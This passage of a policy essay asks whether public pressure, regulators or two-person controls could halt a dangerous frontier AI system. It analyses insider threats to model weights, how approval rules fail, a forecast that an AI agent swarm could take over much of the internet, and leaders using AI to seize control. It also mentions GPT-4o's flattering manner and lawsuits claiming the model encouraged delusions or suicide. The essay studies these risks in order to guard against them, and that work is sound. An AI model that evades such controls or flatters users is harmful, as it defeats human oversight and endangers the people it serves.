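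The forecast was plausible but untested. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the Chinese commerce ministry's attack on Amodei's essay partly to its request that Washington stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The plan would have slowed both countries while cutting off China's chips, so Beijing's anger is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer to slow both equally. Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

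Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Amodei. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported his idea on 3 September, nine days before the essay, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

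The bill would supply the missing legal authority, but it would not by itself give the department the evidence to judge whether an unfinished system could disempower humanity. The company training the system would hold that evidence. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which suggests that officials might find willing informants. But Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

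Public opinion was not decisive in September. Polls already showed majorities uneasy about the pace of AI, and larger majorities would probably not have moved Trump. If Trump had changed his mind, some kind of slowdown might well have followed, since the heads of the two leading American companies were asking for one. The Constitution bars him from being elected again, so he has less reason than most politicians to fear voters. His party still has to face voters, and Hendrix notes that Democrats used the refusal against Republicans in the midterm campaign. Any effect of that pressure will come later, through a different Congress or president.

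The industry's willingness to halt a dangerous system is also in doubt. Alex Bores pointed out that while OpenAI's leaders were calling for restraint, the company was working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory independent audits in several states. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. He and Trump therefore largely agree about an American halt without China. Amodei's condition is reasonable if China would otherwise catch up, but it makes the halt he would accept depend on the consent of the Chinese government, over which American voters have almost no influence.

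### An agency that already had the power

California's order against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows how much easier it is to halt a system when the authority to do so already exists. In May 2026 a passenger posted that his Waymo had driven through cones at highway speed in a closed construction zone, with police chasing it. "Genuinely thought we were about to die," he wrote (quoted in SFist, 2026). After Waymo suspended and later resumed its freeway service, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone near San Francisco, and a driver filmed one trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

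On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department added the restriction to the company's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Nobody had been injured in the construction-zone incident.

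Each step was easier than it would be for a frontier model. Anybody on the road could see the danger. A 2012 state law had led to a permit system, so officials did not need to ask the legislature for authority. The order applied to one company, whose large, recognisable vehicles could not use a freeway unnoticed. Passengers lost little, because the cars could still drive on city streets.

Public opinion in November probably had little to do with the order. The department announced it on 17 November, six days after it took effect, so there was no public campaign to respond to. Ordinary people had contributed by taking videos as witnesses and, years before, by electing the representatives who created the permit system. The order didn't depend on general hostility to AI, and Californians who loved Waymo might have wanted it too.

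The agency's power to end a business also lets it punish a company for hiding things, once it finds out. California State Assembly staff note that Cruise, an earlier competitor of Waymo, lost its passenger permit and its permit for testing without a human operator after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The department said Cruise had at first withheld footage of the dragging. An AI regulator would find a hidden test result much harder to discover than an injured pedestrian.

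### How acceptance could close the room for a halt

People could make a halt impossible without believing that AI should replace or rule humanity. They might only want to keep a particular system.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users badly missed the older model's warm, often flattering manner, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. Users protested on social media under the slogan "keep4o". Within about a day Altman promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did.

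OpenAI tried again in January 2026, when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so this could mean several hundred thousand people. An online petition to keep the model gathered roughly 20,000 signatures, and protesters flooded the live chat of a show Altman was appearing on, but OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

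The protests therefore won a delay of about six months. They succeeded when the withdrawal was sudden and the model was easy to restore, and failed after most users had moved on. This is weak evidence that attachment could block a serious halt, because OpenAI was retiring an outdated product and had not declared an emergency. But it is worrying that defenders of GPT-4o still wanted it back at the second protest, when families were already suing OpenAI over claims that the model had encouraged delusions or suicide. People who stand to lose a companion also care far more than a typical voter who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast. If a dangerous system had 50 million users this attached, a politician might hear from them every day and from the majority only at elections.

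Economic dependence could be a bigger obstacle because it affects even people who have no affection for AI. Once a hospital or tax office has reorganized its work around an AI system and dismissed the staff who knew the old methods, switching the system off stops the work. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, even though the update affected less than 1% of Windows machines and the company released a fix the same day.

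The harm from a halt would be immediate and visible, while the disaster it prevented would remain hypothetical, so even people who had supported the halt might soon want it lifted. Society also comes to depend on AI through millions of separate decisions, each of which may be sensible, and the public acquiesces without ever voting on whether society should become unable to switch AI off. A government could reduce this danger by requiring essential services to keep a tested way of working without AI, much as hospitals keep generators.

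A belief that AI systems have rights could also make a halt harder, because switching off a machine would seem like harming someone. If the law recognised those rights, a company or an advocate might ask a court to delay the order. For now this is the least likely of the three obstacles, because American support for legal rights for sentient AI has been falling. The conflict is also limited, because a halt only requires people to stop running a system, and they can keep the weights and restart it later. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Someone who thinks AI systems matter morally could accept a suspension that preserved the weights, unless the system was copying itself and the only safe course was to delete it.

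### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's decision to give up nuclear energy is probably the best-known case of public opinion forcing the shutdown of a powerful technology. In autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors offline. About 200,000 people marched against nuclear power later that month, and the next day Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

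German reactors faced the same tsunami risk in June as in February, so a change in physical risk does not explain the reversal. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said the accident had changed her own view of nuclear power. If that is the whole explanation, one official's change of mind was decisive. But she also had an election approaching in a state where the Greens were strong, and governments without a large anti-nuclear movement, such as France's, kept their reactors after the same accident. Public opinion was probably decisive, though the accident triggered the reversal.

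Germany's anti-nuclear movement had been building for decades before the Fukushima accident. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, the Greens entered parliament in 1983, and a coalition that included them passed the first phase-out law in 2002. After the accident, Germany could return to that law, and the Greens were ready to take votes from any government that refused. But the legal authority to halt reactors was less secure than it seemed. Courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the Biblis plant offline in 2011.

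Germany went through with the halt despite substantial costs. In 2021 the government agreed to compensate four energy companies with about €2.4 billion. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha put the social cost of the exit at about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal that replaced nuclear power. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for three and a half months past the deadline, a mild example of dependence delaying a halt. Public support in 2011 had committed Germany to the exit, and the reactors closed in April 2023 even though a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans now thought it was wrong.

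That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to turn brief public alarm into a lasting halt, but AI differs from nuclear power in important ways. Germany's 17 reactors were at known sites, could not be copied, and stayed closed once their operators shut them down, whereas a halt on a frontier model fails if anyone willing to run it keeps a usable copy of the weights. Germany also did not need other countries to comply. France's continued use of nuclear power gave it no way to dominate Germany, but American officials fear that a lead in AI could give China a way to dominate the United States.

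Germany also had years to carry out its decision. Parliament voted less than four months after Fukushima, which is very fast for a democracy, but the last reactor closed 12 years after the accident. Amodei thought that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A year after Fukushima, nine of Germany's 17 reactors were still running.

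## How far shared control reduces one insider's power

Shared control is meant to ensure that nobody at an AI company can do something irreversible alone. Everyone depends on this while a government works out whether and how to halt a dangerous system. If copying a model's weights takes two people's approval, an engineer who would welcome the end of humanity needs a second person to agree, or at least to approve without looking closely. This reduces any one insider's leverage, so the counterargument's third premise is correct, but how much it does so depends on who the second person is and who can change the rule.

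### From nuclear weapons to model weights

Armed forces adopted shared control for nuclear weapons long before anyone applied it to AI. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the purpose is to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or its critical parts. The rule covers mistakes as well as sabotage, and it works only if the second person knows the job well enough to recognise a wrong step. Crews may break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. It applies to the people who handle the weapons but not to the president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

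Banks use the same idea, often called the *four-eyes principle*, for vaults and large payments, but it is not foolproof. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a study of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites, mentions a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves still took £26 million from it in 2004.

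AI companies have borrowed the practice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, published in May 2025 when the company moved to a stricter level of safeguards, lists "two-party authorization for model weight access" among more than 100 security controls. Another control limits how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which could slow a theft even if both approvers were disloyal.

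Anthropic promised only limited protection against its own staff. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the company's policy, which covered "basic insider risk" but treated "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope at this level. The policy counts an insider as sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, and this includes the engineer people worry about. The two-party rule presumably applies to such an engineer too, but Anthropic did not promise that its safeguards would be enough.

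The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment sets a condition for release but does not itself require a second person's consent, and somebody still has to judge whether the measures are good enough.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose 5 percent of the people who can approve access would help an AI against humans. Nobody has measured this figure. If one approver can act alone, the chance that a randomly chosen approver would help the AI is 5 percent. If two randomly chosen approvers must agree, the chance that both would help it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, which is twenty times smaller.

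That holds if the approvers' views are unrelated, which is unlikely among colleagues. Statisticians measure how alike two people's views tend to be with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's view reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if the two always agree. If s is the share of approvers who would help, the chance that both members of a random pair would is

s² + ρs(1 − s).

With s at 5 percent and ρ at 0.3, the chance that both approvers would help is about 1.7 percent, or 1 in 60. That is nearly seven times the chance if their views were unrelated, because if the first approver would help, the chance that the second would too is 33.5 percent instead of 5 percent.

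It also matters who picks the approvers. If 40 people are authorised, we should expect two of them to be willing to help. The chance that there are at least two is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ − 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹,

or about 60 percent. A dangerous pair therefore probably exists, though chance would rarely bring its members together. If people can choose who approves their requests, the 60 percent figure is the relevant one, at least for pairs who know about each other. If a separate office assigns approvers at random and a refusal is final, the danger is much closer to 0.25 percent. A shorter list helps as well. With 8 authorised people instead of 40, the chance that at least two would help falls to about 6 percent.

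The table repeats these sums for smaller shares. The last column assumes unrelated views.

| Share who would help | Random pair, unrelated views | Random pair, correlation of 0.3 | At least two among 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.08% |

When views are unrelated, making willing people ten times rarer makes a random pair who are both willing a hundred times rarer. With a correlation of 0.3, such a pair becomes only five or ten times rarer, and the two-person rule at best cuts the danger to about a third. Adding a third approver would not solve the problem. In the beta-binomial model, a standard way of representing such correlation, it lowers the chance that all the approvers are willing only from 1.7 percent to about 0.8 percent.

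The bottom row may be more realistic than the top one, because not everyone who sympathizes would act. In the earlier example of 50 believers among 1,000 staff, only 0.1 percent of the staff would act. If s is that low, the chance that 40 people include two such approvers is about 1 in 1,300. People's reasons for acting may also have little to do with their philosophy. Bunn and Sagan cite research on insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 92 percent of cases followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute.

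The calculations so far assume that approvers who are unwilling to help a malicious insider check every request carefully. Suppose instead that they approve one request in five without checking it. If 5 percent of all approvers are willing to help, the insider would get approval from 24 percent of randomly assigned colleagues, 5 percent because they share the aim and 19 percent because they didn't check. A company worried about successionists might gain more by giving approvers time to check requests properly than by asking for their views on AI replacing humanity.

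Shared control can also do harm when the sensitive action is stopping something. If switching off a model takes two approvals, either person can prevent it. The chance that at least one of two random approvers would side with the AI is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10 percent, compared with 5 percent if one person is in charge. It would be better for a company to require two people to copy or release a model but let any one of them stop it. Approval rules also don't normally cover inaction. The OpenAI staff who saw a warning in June 2026 and let the test continue took no action that would usually need a second signature.

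### Whether a second person makes people more honest

The formula treats people's willingness as fixed, but a partner may change what someone is prepared to do. In experimental games played for small sums of money, pairs often behave worse than individuals.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) ran a bribery game with 192 people in Munich. One player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units. If the official accepted, they could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, at a cost of 4 to the official and 24 to the public. In some groups one official decided, and in others two had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a minute of typed chat, the honest choice took effect. The public's losses were real money, taken from other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

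Single officials completed corrupt deals 25 percent of the time. Pairs did so 47 percent of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they split it. If two officials had each independently agreed 25 percent of the time, both would have agreed about 6 percent of the time. Schikora analysed the chat messages and concluded that arguments about profit had displaced concern for the public. Players also stayed in the same groups for ten rounds, and pairs were better than individuals at maintaining a profitable relationship.

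Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch got a more encouraging result by applying the principle to potential bribers. Two of them had to agree, without communicating, before a bribe went through. The requirement had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, suspected that communication explained the conflicting results, and tested the idea on 177 people in Passau. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. For each successful bribe, the experimenter tore up a blank sheet of paper to represent the harm to society. Individual officials accepted about as often with chat (52 percent of the time) as without it (50 percent). But both officials accepted 41 percent of the bribes when they could chat, compared with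 25 percent when they could not.

In the formula above, the correlation between the two officials was about zero without chat and a little under 0.6 with it. Talking made them agree more often but not noticeably more corrupt on average. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a student's seminar paper and the players were playing for snacks, but it suggests that approvers should record their decisions separately before they discuss them.

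Partners can also encourage each other without talking. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had 20 pairs in Germany roll dice for 20 rounds. The first partner rolled in private and reported a number. The second saw the report, rolled in private and reported a number too. If the reported numbers matched, each partner received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time, but these pairs reported matches 81.5 percent of the time. People who made both rolls themselves also lied, but less, reporting matches 55 percent of the time.

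When one partner lied blatantly, the other seemed to feel free to lie too. Five first partners reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners claimed a match every time. Among the other 15 pairs, only five second partners did so.

Weisel and Shalvi also found that pairs cheated less when the second partner was paid a fixed one euro per round. Reported matches fell to about 42 percent, around half the rate among pairs who shared the profit but still more than twice the honest rate. This is a reason to choose approvers who gain nothing by approving. An employee whose shares will rise when a model ships is poorly placed to judge whether it should ship, and an outside evaluator on a fixed salary is better placed.

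These results don't transfer directly to an AI laboratory. Cheating paid the players and did little harm. Helping an AI against humanity would be the worst crime in history, with no obvious reward for anyone who didn't already believe in it. Thirty seconds of chat would persuade few people to do that. The players also had no way to report a partner, whereas an engineer who proposes a theft to the wrong colleague may be reported and severely punished.

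That threat is probably the main benefit of shared control, which forces a would-be thief to reveal the plan to colleagues. Suppose the engineer approaches colleagues at random, and that 5 percent would help and half of the others would report the approach. The engineer's chance of finding a helper before being reported is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10 percent. If only a tenth of the others would report it, the chance rises to 34 percent.

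People often don't report colleagues who worry them. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and told members of his union that "if a holy war comes, look out". The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them reported the remark. Yemeni authorities later arrested Mobley over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. In the research on computer sabotage, colleagues or supervisors had been worried about 97 percent of the insiders beforehand, but the organisations had ignored the signs.

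### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire. As *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) explains in a summary of Sagan's argument, extra checks help only if they are independent, and each checker may take less care when there are others. Sagan's third reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks.

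Guards can themselves become the threat, as in the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. Officials posted extra security staff at her home in 1984 after a series of death threats. That October, two of her bodyguards killed her. One was a personal favourite who had served her for years, and the other was new. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

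Bodyguards are different from approvers, though, because each bodyguard carries a gun and can use it alone, so adding one gives another person the means to do harm. As long as approvers can't use the system alone, adding one gives another person the means to prevent harm. A company could lose this advantage by giving approvers full access to the weights to make requests easier to check.

Sagan's point about taking less care applies more directly to approvers. Before Nidal Hasan, an army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, investigators in San Diego and Washington both knew that he had been emailing a foreign terrorist. Each office thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was. Approvers could make the same mistake. Suppose that a sole approver approves 20 percent of requests without looking, but that each of two approvers does so for 50 percent because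 the other is there. If they skip requests independently, 25 percent will be approved without either of them looking, so adding the second approver makes the check worse.

### Approvers who think alike

One objection to the third premise is that people at frontier companies have too much in common to check one another. If supporting handover is as respectable in San Francisco as Teslo's impressions suggest, a correlation of 0.3 might be too low. Gatherings like Faggella's symposium also make it safer to look for allies, because the guests have already shown they will listen.

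Security experts seem to underestimate groups of insiders. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security specialists in which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies among insiders accounted for about 10 percent of the crimes in one database. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

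The 10 percent figure somewhat supports shared control, since it suggests that most of these crimes did not need several insiders. But someone who can succeed alone has little reason to risk involving a partner. If companies made it impossible to act alone, there would presumably be fewer crimes, and conspiracies would make up a larger share of them.

Companies can make approvers less alike by choosing them from different backgrounds. A security officer who has never worked on models is less likely to share a researcher's hopes for them, and an outside evaluator is less likely still. If sensitive actions needed the consent of the independent evaluators that Amodei proposed, at least one approval would have to come from outside the company's culture. Without the power to withhold consent, the evaluators could warn people about a decision but not block it.

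Shared control is much less useful against a decision that everyone involved considers proper, which is closer to what worries Jasmine Sun. If a company's leaders all wanted to release a system that would take lasting control of society, they could easily find two people to sign, and nobody would have broken a rule.

### Leaders who can change the rule

A company's leaders can also abolish a rule that gets in their way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access to the most powerful systems, citing reasons such as productivity or legal liability. Employees would find it hard to stop them. The report is about people using AI to seize power for themselves, and it makes no claim about how many would try. But a chief executive who wanted AI to replace humanity would need much the same access.

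Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but give several reasons for having them anyway. A leader can't single-handedly remove government oversight, or terms of service that software enforces. Other safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden and their supporters have argued for them convincingly. A leader may also never think of seizing power unless there is a clear opportunity.

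That last reason applies more to an executive who drifts into wanting more power, and who might never be tempted without an easy chance, than to a committed successionist who is looking for one. Davidson and colleagues also warn that many security measures slow down work, and that detailed logs can expose a company to lawsuits. A company that fears losing a race has an incentive to relax these measures, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows that companies can drop voluntary commitments.

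Outside oversight is the most convincing of these replies. If a law required two approvals and an inspector checked the records, a chief executive could not cancel the requirement. Only legislators could, and they answer to voters. The third premise therefore depends partly on the first. A company can restrain its engineers with shared control even if the public is indifferent, but restraining the chief executive probably takes a law, and Congress has not passed one.

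### When AI does the work

Control of large projects has always been shared unofficially, because they need many people and any of them might refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. But refusal offers limited protection when a leader needs only one willing person. In 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line carried out the order.

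The protection is much stronger when a leader needs everyone's cooperation. Suppose each person on a project has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing a terrible order. If the work takes 100 people, the chance that at least one refuses is 99.4 percent. With ten people it is 40 percent, and with two it is about 10 percent. A refusal doesn't always stop a project, but it can alert others.

AI could reduce the number from 100 to two. Researchers currently need access to powerful models to do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues argue that once AI systems can do the research, a company could replace those people and leave only a few senior leaders with access to its best models. In the extreme case, one person could direct millions of AI systems more capable than any human expert. A rule requiring two approvals could remain in force while the company gradually lost the colleagues who might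 have noticed something wrong. This was a forecast in April 2025, and by September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Restricting access also has a benefit. Cutting the list of authorised people from 40 to 8 makes a disloyal pair far less likely, as calculated earlier. So automation may make it harder for an ordinary employee to steal a model while making it easier for a leader to misuse one. Davidson and colleagues recognise a similar conflict. They want companies to share powerful systems with employees, auditors and public bodies so that no small group has exclusive access, but wider access also makes terrorists or hostile states more likely to obtain dangerous capabilities. A company could ease the conflict by letting more people inspect and veto its work without letting more people copy the model.

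AI systems could do some of the checking. Davidson and colleagues want models to refuse to help anyone get around security measures, and to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. But copies of the same model will tend to make the same judgement, so a thousand copies may be little better than one approver. Using models from several developers would help if the models had different faults. Even then, a company would be relying on AI to stop people who would side with AI against humans.

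Davidson and colleagues also recommend dividing development among separate human teams, so that the people who write the rules for a model's behaviour are not the ones who train it. They want this to continue even after AI can do all the work. The company would then pay people to supervise work that it could finish faster without them, largely so that they could still refuse to take part.

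## When insiders act together or move the public

Paying people to supervise AI so that they can refuse to take part helps only if they would want to refuse. If 97 percent of the staff want something, two randomly chosen approvers will both be in favour 94 percent of the time. Shared control therefore weakens individual insiders but not the group. Insiders and the public also change each other's minds, which makes it harder to tell whose views decided an outcome.

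### How OpenAI's staff restored Sam Altman

The figure of 97 percent comes from a real dispute at OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this without consulting anyone. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out reversed the decision and resigned. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and two of the three directors left.

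The threat was believable because the signers had little to lose by leaving. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already hired Altman to lead a new research team and had promised jobs to anyone who followed him. Staying under the board looked worse for them financially, since the crisis endangered a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many people wanted Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped remove him and then signed the letter. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

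The staff were probably decisive as a group, although no single signature was. If most of them had sided with the board, investors could still have complained, but the board would not have faced the threat of a mass resignation. The public had no part in it. The quarrel was more about Altman's honesty than about how fast to build AI, but the board's duties included restraining the company if profit conflicted with its charitable mission. The employees broke no rules, and within five days they had defeated the board that was supposed to oversee their leader.

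### Google and Project Maven

Employees have also acted together to stop their company's work on a military project. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, potentially to improve the targeting of strikes. In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) attributes the decision to the protest. According to an email to the signers, quoted in *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (Bloomberg News, 2018), Google also "will not pursue similar DoD contracts".

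The signers were less than 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google and its parent company. They were enough because they asked Google to give up one contract, which mattered little to its revenue, and because keeping the contract might have driven away skilled staff.

The victory was partial. Common Dreams (2018) reported that Google's existing contract would run until 2019. The Pentagon then continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google has since returned to military work. After it signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026, Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage now appeared limited.

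Google's staff therefore stopped their employer for a while but did not stop the programme. Insiders who want to halt something generally face this disadvantage. Employees who want to halt a dangerous kind of AI have to win at every company able to build it, usually against the wishes of its investors, whereas OpenAI's employees needed to win at only one company and had its investors on their side.

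### A pledge to stop together

In 2026 *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a way for staff at all the companies to act together. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab promised the same. The proposal leaves both numbers open. Walking away could mean taking unpaid leave, or coming to work but agreeing to work only on safety.

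Organisers would first survey researchers to find out which terms they could accept. They would then build a website that checked where each signer worked, kept the names secret until enough people had signed, and published a running count for each lab under a code name. The scheme resembles a crowdfunding campaign that charges its backers only if it reaches its target. Nobody would have to go first, so a researcher who thinks stopping alone would be useless could still sign.

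The pledge would be hard to trigger because every lab must reach the threshold. The proposal lists seven labs, of which two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. If each Chinese lab has a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold and each of the other five has an 80 percent chance, all independent, the pledge would take effect about 1.3 percent of the time. Leaving out the Chinese labs would raise that to 33 percent, but some researchers elsewhere might refuse to stop while Chinese companies carried on.

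Choosing N is also difficult. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so 30 of them taking leave would be symbolic unless they were unusually hard to replace. If 1,000 took leave, it would disrupt the work, but far fewer people would expect a threshold that high to be reached, and those who doubted it might not bother to sign.

Signers would also risk much more than OpenAI's employees did in 2023, because no rich company is offering jobs to people who refuse to build AI. Foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. According to the proposal, there may also be no way to verify that someone works at a lab without some risk of the employer finding out.

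A reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that the labs still needed their researchers, but agreed that the researchers might not have much longer to make a major impact. If AI systems take over more of the research, a strike will disrupt the companies less with each month that passes.

The closest insiders have come to acting together is the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, but its 1,171 signers promised nothing about their own work. Dario Amodei was among them, so his employees needed little courage to sign. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing when he said that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. People who privately worry about AI learn from it that their colleagues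 do too, and a conditional pledge would depend on that knowledge.

It is unclear whether the statement changed any company's behaviour. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But he had just been through the break-in at Hugging Face, which he said he had felt "viscerally", and that would have been reason enough for the remark.

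### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One researcher got far more attention than the 1,171. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic was racing to build superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, though fewer people than that will have read it because X counts repeat views.

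Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Influential researchers had given similar estimates for years. Axios notes that some people took his statement for a blunder and others for a marketing trick before the company sold shares, but the earlier estimates make the marketing theory unnecessary.

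Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that two of the field's best-known figures agreed the next day. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to improve fairly gradually, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a reasonable estimate. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing on AI's dangers for other senators. On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow down. Other major developers supported it within two days, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, but the president still refused.

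Coxon's post may have affected the timing of these events more than their substance. Amodei gave other reasons for his call and had signed the employees' statement in July, and Sanders had floated his ban before Coxon resigned. The post's effect on public opinion is hard to measure, because the pollsters who ran national polls in late September had not asked the same questions just before it appeared. Some of the attention went to sceptics, such as the computer scientist Cal Newport, who replied that the companies had no idea how to create superintelligent machines.

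Even so, Coxon gained influence by giving up his access. On the definitions used here, he became a member of the public the day he left, but people listened because of where he had worked. A rule requiring two approvals could not have given him that influence or taken it away. Hubinger, who did not resign, may have mattered as much, because his support made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

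That autumn people argued over whether other worried employees should copy Coxon. The essayist Scott Alexander criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). He wanted to preserve the option of having the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, added that Alexander's option is in practice the same as the nationalist case for racing ahead, since in both the good side must get there first.

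Coxon's case supports Mowshowitz on publicity, though a tenth such resignation would probably get much less of it. Resignations also leave fewer worried people inside the company. A single famous resignation does almost no harm in this way, but a large number could. If half of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about AI, and 200 of the worried ones resign and the company replaces them with people who are not, the chance that a random pair of approvers includes at least one worried person falls from 75 to 51 percent.

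### How distress might spread successionist ideas

Coxon stopped building what he feared. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* helps explain how people who carry on may ease the tension between their fears and their work by deciding that replacement would be good or inevitable.

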